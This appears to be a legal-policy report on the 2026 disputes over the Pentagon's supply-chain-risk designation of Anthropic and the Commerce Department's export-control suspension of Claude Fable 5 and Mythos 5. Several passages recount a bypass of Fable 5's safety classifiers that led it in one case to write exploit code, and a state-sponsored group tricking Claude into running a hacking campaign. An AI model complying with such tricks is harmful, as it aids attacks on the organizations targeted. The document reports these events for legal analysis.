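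| Route to court | An ordinary suit in a district court | A petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, and no other court | The same |

The less-intrusive-measures test is the main check on all three powers. An agency worried about a model might test each new version more thoroughly, keep the model out of weapons but allow it in office work, or decline to renew a contract. Under section 3252, the Pentagon must tell Congress which less intrusive measures it considered and why they would not be enough.

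Section 4713, unlike section 3252, gives the company a chance to respond in writing. But the agency head can postpone this step if he determines that "an urgent national security interest" requires him to act at once, as the D.C. Circuit explains in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He must then give the company notice and hear its response as soon as practicable.

### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

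Before the dispute, the Pentagon had treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. Its counterintelligence agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and officials asked Anthropic to drop all its usage limits. Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Both limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

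From December to March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for research and engineering, politely traded draft contract language by email. In public the two sides were blunter. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" on these uses of AI, and Hegseth said the Pentagon would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars". At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but set his deadline for 5 p.m. on February 27. On February 26, Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

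At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump posted that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the six-month phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that Anthropic had delivered "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". He ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and declared that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

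The Pentagon wrote down its reasons afterwards. In a four-page risk memorandum dated March 2, Michael, who was still negotiating the contract, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during an operation. He wrote that the risk had grown as the company behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth made the formal determinations on March 3, one under each statute, and Anthropic received the Pentagon's letters the next day. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying "I think we are very close here."

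By then the Treasury, the State Department and other civilian agencies had begun ending their use of Claude because of the president's post. Later that week the Pentagon's chief information officer told its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Two lawsuits

Anthropic had to sue twice because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. On March 9, it filed a lawsuit in San Francisco challenging the posts and the section 3252 designation, and a petition in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, challenging the section 4713 exclusion.

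On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against the posts and the section 3252 designation. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from moving to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides then agreed to let that appeal wait for the D.C. Circuit.

The D.C. Circuit was less receptive, and on April 8 three judges refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while they reviewed it. In the order, posted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), they said that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as a supply-chain risk and what counts as urgent. They based their decision on the balance of harms, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets vital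 AI technology "during an active military conflict".

The court agreed to hear the case quickly. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that by June 4 the Pentagon had answered Anthropic's request to reconsider and left the exclusion in place, and that the court joined a second petition to the first later that month.

On August 27 Judge Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal. A week later the government told the D.C. Circuit that her ruling did not help Anthropic there because the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to deny both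 petitions.

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13, and the request was pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon's exclusion under section 4713 is in force, but the section 3252 designation and the government-wide ban are not.

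### What the California judge decided

The First Amendment bars officials from punishing a company for its speech, even by taking away something they had no duty to give it, such as the chance of a contract. A company that claims retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would deter a person of "ordinary firmness" from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The government can still win by proving that it would have taken the same action even without the speech.

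Judge Lin rejected the government's argument that Anthropic was only bargaining over a contract and so had not engaged in protected speech. Anthropic had argued publicly about how far the government should use AI for surveillance and killing, and speech on a public question does not lose protection because it also concerns a contract. The government did not dispute that a ban of this size would deter others from speaking. The evidence of motive included Hegseth's complaint about "arrogance", the president's about "Leftwing nut jobs", and a risk memorandum that listed the company's behavior in the press as a reason for distrust. Nothing in the record mentioned a supply-chain risk before the dispute reached the newspapers.

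The government then had to show that it would have taken the same steps against a company that refused the same terms quietly, and it said it would have. But its lawyers had also told the court that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model to reflect its own moral views, whatever contract it signed. Judge Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the government's actions by accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27, which made it hard to argue that its refusal had caused them. The usage limits had also been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and cleared it for more sensitive work.

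Courts usually give the government more room when it acts as a customer than when it regulates the public. Since *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), they have weighed a contractor's speech against the agency's interest in running its business. Judge Lin held that this more lenient test did not apply, because a customer does not ban a supplier from the whole government and order thousands of other companies to boycott it. She added that the government would lose even under it. At the hearing she asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the government's lawyer would not say yes or no.

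She also ruled against the Pentagon on grounds unrelated to speech. In her view, section 3252 deals with covert acts and hacking, and a supplier that openly insists on a contract term is not an adversary plotting sabotage. The Pentagon's notices to Congress did not discuss any less intrusive measure. Its regulations required a risk assessment from the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead. His account also changed. On March 17 he warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off mid-operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from new versions.

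The judge also found that the government had violated due process by acting before Anthropic could respond, with no emergency to justify the haste. She relied on a ruling the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier in favor of Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military company" without proper notice. Notice mattered in Anthropic's case because the main fear in the memorandum rested on a mistake that Anthropic could have explained in a day. Once a copy of Claude is running on a Pentagon system, Anthropic cannot reach it, change it or turn it off, and the government did not dispute this in court.

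Judge Lin ruled against Anthropic on one claim, holding that the company had not shown that the president lacked authority to tell every agency to stop using its products. This matters for anyone drafting a law, because a president who gives neutral reasons for dropping a vendor and leaves private contractors alone would be much harder to stop.

### What the D.C. Circuit decided

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continuing to build Claude into its systems posed the kind of risk the 2018 Act covers. He relied on three facts. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. And a recent dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure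 that the model would perform when needed.

Restrictions that a vendor builds in openly and without malice fit the definition in section 4713 only if the words "otherwise manipulate" cover them. That reading is possible, since a model that declines a task does "deny" its user a function. But "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious code, and courts often interpret the last item in a list in light of the others.

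Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought this definition did not cover Anthropic. If a majority had agreed with her, the court would have decided the case without ruling on the First Amendment question. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling when Congress's statements point to a different kind of threat.

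If the majority's reading stands, an agency head could call almost any major AI developer a supply-chain risk, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The first refusal in the court's account came from a commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and Anthropic fixed the problem. CCIA, the computer industry's trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the range of conduct that counts as a risk and creates uncertainty for contractors.

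The majority rejected the retaliation claim because it concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting stricter AI regulation. It also found no due process violation, since the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair chance to contest it.

### Why the two courts disagreed

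The courts split partly because the statutes differ. Judge Lin had to find an adversary under section 3252, but the D.C. Circuit did not have to find one under the 2018 Act. The 2018 Act also expressly allows an agency to act before hearing from the company in urgent cases, and section 3252 has no such provision.

The courts were also judging different acts. The California case challenged the two posts themselves, which barred Anthropic from agencies with no role in national security and from private deals with military contractors. Neither ban is easy to explain as a precaution against a faulty model. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which looks much more like a customer's decision. An official could have a lawful reason for that narrower exclusion and still impose the broader bans out of spite.

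This does not fully reconcile the rulings, because Judge Lin also struck down the formal section 3252 designation, which is narrower than the other designation Hegseth signed that day. The records were not very different either. In the Washington case, too, the Pentagon's reasons came largely from an under secretary's memorandum, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). But Judge Lin also considered sworn statements from Anthropic's staff about how its models work, which the government did not rebut, and Michael's "very close" email, which she admitted as evidence of bad faith.

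The courts differed mostly in what they inferred from the same events. The dispute over the overseas operation began when an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's role in it. Judge Lin considered the question inconsequential because Amodei soon confirmed that Anthropic had no objection, but the D.C. Circuit saw it as a reason to doubt whether Claude would be available the next time.

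This reflects a disagreement about how far courts should defer to the government. The D.C. Circuit treated the choice of a military supplier as a judgment for the Defense Secretary, who needed only adequate support for it. Judge Lin agreed that the government deserves deference on national security, but said it deserves none on what the First Amendment means or on whether its stated reasons are its real ones. A court that asks only whether the evidence could support a designation will rarely discover that officials had another motive. Anyone drafting a new power can therefore expect the standard of review to determine the outcome of many cases.

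### The case for the government, and the replies

The government's better argument is that a future version of Claude could refuse a military task in a situation no test had covered. It no longer rests its case on the fear that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a battle. Nobody, including the developer, can read a model's weights and list everything it will do, and tests can only sample its behavior. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to follow written principles, which it calls a constitution, and a change in that training could lead to such a refusal. The armed forces cannot avoid this by keeping an old version for years, because their rivals will be using newer ones. At the May hearing, Judge Katsas put aside the heated rhetoric and the supposed kill switch and said that the Pentagon still had this concern: "The model is unpredictable." The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle,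 added that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

Another argument appeals to democracy. Voters choose the president and Congress, who answer for how the country fights, and nobody elected Amodei. On this view, a supplier that adds its own limits to those in the law is in effect making military policy. Michael reported that in December Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a red line, and no commander could work that way with a missile in the air. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a group allied with the administration, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he thinks Judge Lin gave too little weight to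 the "operational uncertainty" that follows when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses.

Ending Anthropic's own contract would not have removed Claude from the Pentagon, because other contractors build it into their products. Trusting a bad supplier is also a worse mistake than excluding a good one, because soldiers may die as a result, whereas a wrongful exclusion means that the supplier loses money and the Pentagon makes do with another.

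These are good reasons for the Pentagon not to use Claude in weapons, but they are weaker reasons for a designation. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that a government that dislikes a model can decline to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon could also have used its contracts to require contractors to leave Claude out of sensitive systems. Michael's memorandum did not mention subcontractors as a reason for the designation or explain why such measures would be inadequate.

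The worry about unpredictable models applies to every developer, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other models. Anthropic differed from other developers in openly refusing the Pentagon's terms. A company that meant to sabotage the armed forces would have accepted those terms and kept quiet. The Pentagon also tests each new version of Claude before using it and decides for itself whether to install it.

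As for democracy, Congress is elected too, and it let the Pentagon exclude suppliers under stated conditions. Upholding those conditions does not put a company in charge of military policy. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from", and a supplier that the Pentagon can replace cannot veto its decisions. The argument from democracy is much stronger against a supplier that nobody can replace, but banning that supplier would deprive the armed forces of something they need.

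The government's conduct also weakens its case. Besides threatening earlier to commandeer Claude, it kept using Claude for the transition after the ban, and by April the National Security Agency was reportedly deploying Anthropic's Mythos model. Officials would probably not have used these models if they believed that Anthropic might poison them.

### Contractors' private business

Neither statute lets the Pentagon dictate what a contractor does in work unrelated to the government. Hegseth's post claimed that power, but in court the government admitted that the claim had no statutory basis and did not defend it.

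The Justice Department described the section 3252 designation more narrowly to Judge Lin, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Under that description, an aerospace company, for example, could not build Claude into mission-planning software for a classified Pentagon system if Anthropic was formally a subcontractor on the project. Its programmers could still use Claude under a general license to write code for another classified Pentagon system, unless the Pentagon barred that by a separate instruction. The designation would not affect the company's use of Claude to answer questions from airlines that buy its parts, or its work for other federal agencies.

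These assurances were about section 3252, but the exclusion now in force rests on section 4713. That section reaches beyond national security systems and can cover contractors' own computers when they handle certain sensitive government information. In a March memorandum, the chief information officer also told officials to put the ban into all current and future contracts with defense companies. The airline business is still outside the exclusion, but the programmers may now fall within it.

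Many contractors will act before the legal questions are settled. In October, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company that depends on Pentagon contracts has little reason to risk them for a coding tool when rival tools are available. Before the March injunction, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns about the ban, and one partner had switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

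Judge Lin ruled that Hegseth's order to contractors was a final agency action, which a court can review and set aside, even though he issued it on social media. An official therefore cannot avoid judicial review by skipping formal procedures. But the Pentagon had not withdrawn the order by her August ruling, and it has wide freedom to choose its contractors. It could enforce the boycott by quietly passing over companies that kept working with Anthropic, and those companies would find it very hard to prove why they lost a contract.

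## Can the government cut off access to a model already on sale?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market three days after their launch. It required a license before any foreign national could use the models, and Anthropic, which had no quick way to tell foreigners from Americans, switched them off for everyone. The department did not order the company to stop serving Americans, because export law gives it no power to do that. The order's legal basis is weak in several places, but the department withdrew it after 18 days and there is no sign that a court ever ruled on it, so a later administration could try the same thing.

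### Export controls and the is-informed letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control exports of "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, without first declaring an emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* notes that the Act has no expiry date. The Defense Production Act, by contrast, must be renewed periodically, which gives Congress a regular chance to revise it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the Export Control Reform Act through the Export Administration Regulations.

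An exporter normally starts with the Commerce Control List, which sorts sensitive items into numbered categories and shows which countries require a license for each. Most other American items still fall under the regulations, but they need a license only for certain countries, buyers or uses. Advanced AI chips are on the list. The Biden administration added a category for model weights in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, which it does not enforce.

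The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* contains the rule on deemed exports, which covers technology and source code. If an engineer in California explains a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague on a work visa, the law treats the conversation as an export to India. The rule exempts citizens, permanent residents and certain "protected individuals", according to the bureau's guidance page, *Deemed Exports*.

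The bureau can use an is-informed letter to bypass the list privately, without publishing a draft or taking comments. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the bureau usually sends these letters to makers of chips or chip-making equipment about particular Chinese customers, and often follows up with a public rule. The 2022 letter to Nvidia was broader, but it still covered only certain chips and two countries.

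Few companies will defy such a letter while they dispute its legality. A willful violation of the Act carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, far more than the penalty for disobeying a priority order. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the letter to Anthropic threatened criminal charges.

### What the Act keeps away from the courts

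The Administrative Procedure Act requires most federal agencies to publish proposed rules for comment and lets courts set aside decisions that are arbitrary or skip a required step. Judge Lin used that law to review Hegseth's order to defense contractors. But Congress exempted export control functions under the 2018 Act from both the rulemaking and judicial-review provisions, with narrow exceptions such as civil penalties (50 U.S.C. 4821, reproduced in Justia's *Sec. 4821*, 2024).

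A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution. If Anthropic had sued over the June letter, it could have claimed retaliation for its speech, as it did in California. It could also have argued that the Commerce Secretary had gone entirely beyond his statutory powers, but in 2025 the Supreme Court compared that kind of claim to a Hail Mary pass. A judge hearing such a claim does not consider whether the decision was sensible or supported by the evidence, so several of the objections below might fail even though they would probably succeed under the ordinary standard.

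### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, a week after the president signed an executive order with a promise not to create mandatory licensing. The two products share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that might help a cyberattack.

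Within days, officials learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The information came through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Officials tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release and sent the letter when that failed, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*.

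The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a license to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered the company's own foreign staff. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. By midnight Anthropic had disabled both models for every user in the world, though its older models stayed available.

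Talks the following Monday did not resolve the dispute. On June 26 Lutnick wrote again, dropping the Mythos 5 license requirement for about 100 vetted US institutions, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained restricted, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported.

On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had first agreed to a list of security commitments, according to a letter described by DW. Lutnick wrote publicly that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

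### Two accounts of the bypass

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the public account of the government's side given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, which in his view enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In his account, Anthropic refused, putting its consumer product ahead of safety, and the government reluctantly used export controls.

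Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow bypass that had turned up a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company said it had received only verbal evidence from the government and that the letter gave no details of the danger. It also argued that no developer can make a model impossible to trick, so recalling models over every narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases.

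Two and a half weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a fact missing from the company's first statement. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including some of its own older and weaker ones, and all eight could write the same code. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often. By Anthropic's account, the Commerce Department's testing center considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

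Anthropic has an interest in making the bypass look trivial. But it named the models it had tested, so others can check the comparison, whereas Sacks gave a description but no test results. Officials can argue that Anthropic fixed the problem only under pressure, and Anthropic can reply that a problem it could fix in under three weeks did not justify a worldwide shutdown.

Neither side's account explains why the order covered Mythos 5. The bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards, and Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards because Anthropic had vetted its users. Those users, who were defending software against attack, lost access to their best tool for two weeks.

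### The two provisions in the letter

Lutnick relied partly on 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which lets the department impose interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" by telling a company that it needs a license. But the provision covers only technology that the government has already identified through a process set out in the same section. According to the text on FindLaw, that process requires several departments to consider how far other countries have developed the technology and whether controls would work, and to allow a period for public notice and comment.

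No public record suggests that the process had identified either model, and both had been out for three days. Four members of the House asked Lutnick about this in a letter that Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Government lawyers could point out that in 2018 the bureau asked for comments on broad fields that might contain such technologies, including artificial intelligence. But the bureau was asking for advice on what to identify, and a court would have to read that request very broadly to cover a product launched eight years later. The government's practical argument is better, because an interim control is of little use if officials must first wait for comments. Even the bureau has found that sorting technologies into "emerging" and "foundational" delayed controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease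 Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies*.

Section 4817 also requires the Secretary, when setting the level of control, to consider which countries are already under restrictions, who will use the technology, and for what purpose. A worldwide license requirement does not distinguish between countries, users, or uses.

Lutnick also relied on a regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), which lets the bureau send an is-informed letter about "specific exports" that carry an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* defines the forbidden use narrowly, as developing, producing, operating or maintaining listed military items in support of bodies such as Russia's GRU. Lutnick did not explain which of those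 activities the models would assist.

The government had some reason to worry about foreign spies. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked Claude into doing most of the work in a hacking campaign against about thirty organizations, and that a few of the intrusions succeeded. A rule that blocked only Chinese accounts would also be easy to evade, since a user in Shanghai can appear to be in Toronto. But the regulation refers to specific exports and named countries. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the finding of risk had a factual basis but considers the worldwide scope unprecedented. A court could reasonably uphold the order for users linked to the listed countries and strike it down for everyone else.

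Applying for a license would not have helped much, because the bureau reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial. Anthropic would have had to overcome that presumption before a nurse in Denmark could use Fable 5.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Both provisions apply only to exports and similar transfers. A person who uses Fable 5 sends a request to a server and gets an answer back, but the model stays on the server. The government therefore has to show that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it or releasing the technology in it.

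The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* defines a release as an inspection that "reveals" technology or source code to a foreign person, or an exchange of technology or source code with one. Fable's users see neither its weights nor its source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the bureau treated remote use of software as a service and not an export if the user received no technology or source code. In 2016 it added that potential access to technology is not by itself a release.

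Commerce's most plausible reply is that selling a model's answers gradually releases the model, if enough answers can reproduce its abilities. In this kind of copying, called distillation, someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new one on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models this way. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing a model's answers to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. If the possibility of laborious copying does not make sharing object code a release of the source code, it is hard to see why it should make selling a chatbot's answers a release of the model.

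Rozenshtein suggests that the government could instead treat some of a model's answers as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. This would avoid the difficulty about release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick restricted the models themselves, not particular answers, and he did not name the items those answers would help to build.

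Officials could have aimed at three different things, and the law supports them to very different degrees.

| What the government restricts | How well export law fits | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Well, because they are the technology itself | Foreign staff who work with the weights, and anyone abroad who would receive a copy |
| Dangerous answers | Arguably, if an answer is necessary to develop or use a controlled item | Foreign users who ask for such content, provided that the company's filters work |
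| All use of the model | Poorly, because the bureau has long treated remote use as a service | Every foreign user, whatever the request |

A restriction on weights has the firmest legal basis, but it would not have affected Fable 5's ordinary users, who never hold the weights. It would have denied access to foreign researchers at Anthropic, including some of the people best placed to repair the safeguards. Restricting dangerous answers targets the harm officials feared most directly, but the dispute would then again be about whether Anthropic's filters were good enough. A ban on all foreign use makes sense only as a precaution by a government that does not trust the filters.

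### The customer's lawsuit

Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the lawsuit came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, which makes litigation software, had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. On June 23 it asked the federal court in Washington to vacate the order and announced that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under both the 2018 Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and that the model counted as informational material, which the emergency statute exempts from control.

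Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the judge had no order to vacate. There is no sign of a ruling on the merits in *Legion Legaltech v. United States*. Courts sometimes let a case continue after the government backs down, because an agency could otherwise escape review by dropping a practice and resuming it later. Legion would have had to persuade the judge that the threat remained, and then overcome the Act's exclusion of ordinary judicial review.

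Few orders to cut off access to a model will last long enough for a court to decide whether they are lawful. A company has a strong reason to negotiate because it loses customers every day its model is offline, and a settlement ends the case before the court rules. A law that allowed such orders would need to provide for a court that can rule within days.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a bill to extend export controls to remote use. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. Two Republicans and two Democrats had introduced a Senate version in December 2025, which went to the Banking Committee. Supporters were still pressing for the bill in late June, including FDD Action in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The supporters mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting American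 chips that they cannot legally buy.

The bill weakens the government's case for the June order, because Congress would hardly need to grant a power that the Commerce Department already had. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) explains that the bureau does not consider cloud computing services to be exports. But courts are wary of reading much into unpassed bills, and legislators sometimes clarify an existing power to end a dispute about it. The Senate sponsors claimed only that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address" remote access (McCormick's office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

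The *Remote Access Security Act* would give the Commerce Secretary much of the authority he lacked in June if it became law. The text passed by the House defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from a different location than the item's. The Secretary must determine that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. A foreign person's use of a model on a server in Virginia would fit this definition whether that person was in Berlin or Boston, but an American's use would not.

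The bill adds few checks. The Secretary must keep two committees informed of planned regulations but explicitly does not need their approval. An is-informed letter is arguably not a regulation, so he could send another like the June letter without telling either committee. The bill also keeps the 2018 Act's exclusion of judicial review. A drafter who wants to stop Chinese firms from renting chips could limit the power to computing hardware, or to users tied to named countries, instead of covering every item foreigners can reach over a network.

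### The emergency economic powers statute

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act would have given the government a stronger legal basis for restricting services than export law does. In a declared emergency, the president may prohibit dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. Banning named Chinese or Russian organizations from using a model would therefore be fairly ordinary.

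The Supreme Court's tariff ruling in *Learning Resources v. Trump* would not by itself defeat a ban on supplying a particular customer, because such a ban is not a tax. A worldwide ban on a leading model would be more vulnerable to challenge. Opponents could invoke the major questions doctrine, and a court could be as skeptical of reading a worldwide licensing system into the same decades-old statute as the Supreme Court was of reading tariffs into it.

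Officials would also need a declared emergency that covered the danger. A likely candidate is the one in Executive Order 13873, which concerns foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American communications technology. But that order was about technology coming into the United States, and it told agencies to identify particular adversaries, while a ban on all foreigners would not single out any.

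The exemption for informational materials is a bigger obstacle. Congress wanted books, films and news to move freely even to and from countries under sanctions, and it made the exemption cover any format. In 2020 two federal judges relied on it when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A person can read an answer from Fable 5, so it looks more like a publication than a set of weights does. The government could reply that working attack code is a tool, even though people can read it.

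The export regulations generally lack this exemption, as Harvard Law Review notes, but the Secretary may not use section 4817 against technology "described in section 1702(b)", where the emergency statute lists its exemptions. Lutnick relied on section 4817, so the same objection applies to at least that half of his legal basis. The military-intelligence regulation has no such clause.

A company also has better access to the courts under the emergency statute. It can challenge Treasury sanctions under the Administrative Procedure Act, while the export statute largely bars such challenges to decisions made under it. Judges can therefore do less about a bad decision under the export statute, which is also the law that fits AI models less closely.

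### The costs to users and allies

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Businesses that had built products on it lost access overnight and did not get it back for nearly three weeks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that companies and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. American customers fared no better, although the order was not aimed at them.

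The order was also hard to enforce against the people it was aimed at. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, says that users can disguise their location and that the order did not stop an American from passing answers to a foreigner. The government placed no similar control on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which could find the same flaws. R Street argues that a selective order with no published criteria gives developers a reason to build AI elsewhere.

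Reddie raises the possibility that Anthropic's decision to shut everyone out also served a political purpose. Anthropic could have kept serving some customers, since two weeks later it and Commerce restored Mythos 5 to a list of named institutions. But few companies would have risked a partial shutdown on a Friday evening, with the order already in force and criminal penalties in the letter. Even a few days to comply would have let Anthropic keep serving American companies whose staff it could verify.

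Other governments learned that Washington can withdraw a model within hours, from allies as well as rivals. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defense, and that few countries can build their own. They describe the risk of losing access as a future one, since most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings. The alternative for many users is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and no government can recall. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released one called Kimi K3. On a simulated corporate network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. As that gap narrows, cutting off an American model becomes a less effective way to keep dangerous abilities from foreign spies, and it sends more customers to competitors.

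### Was the order a justified last resort?

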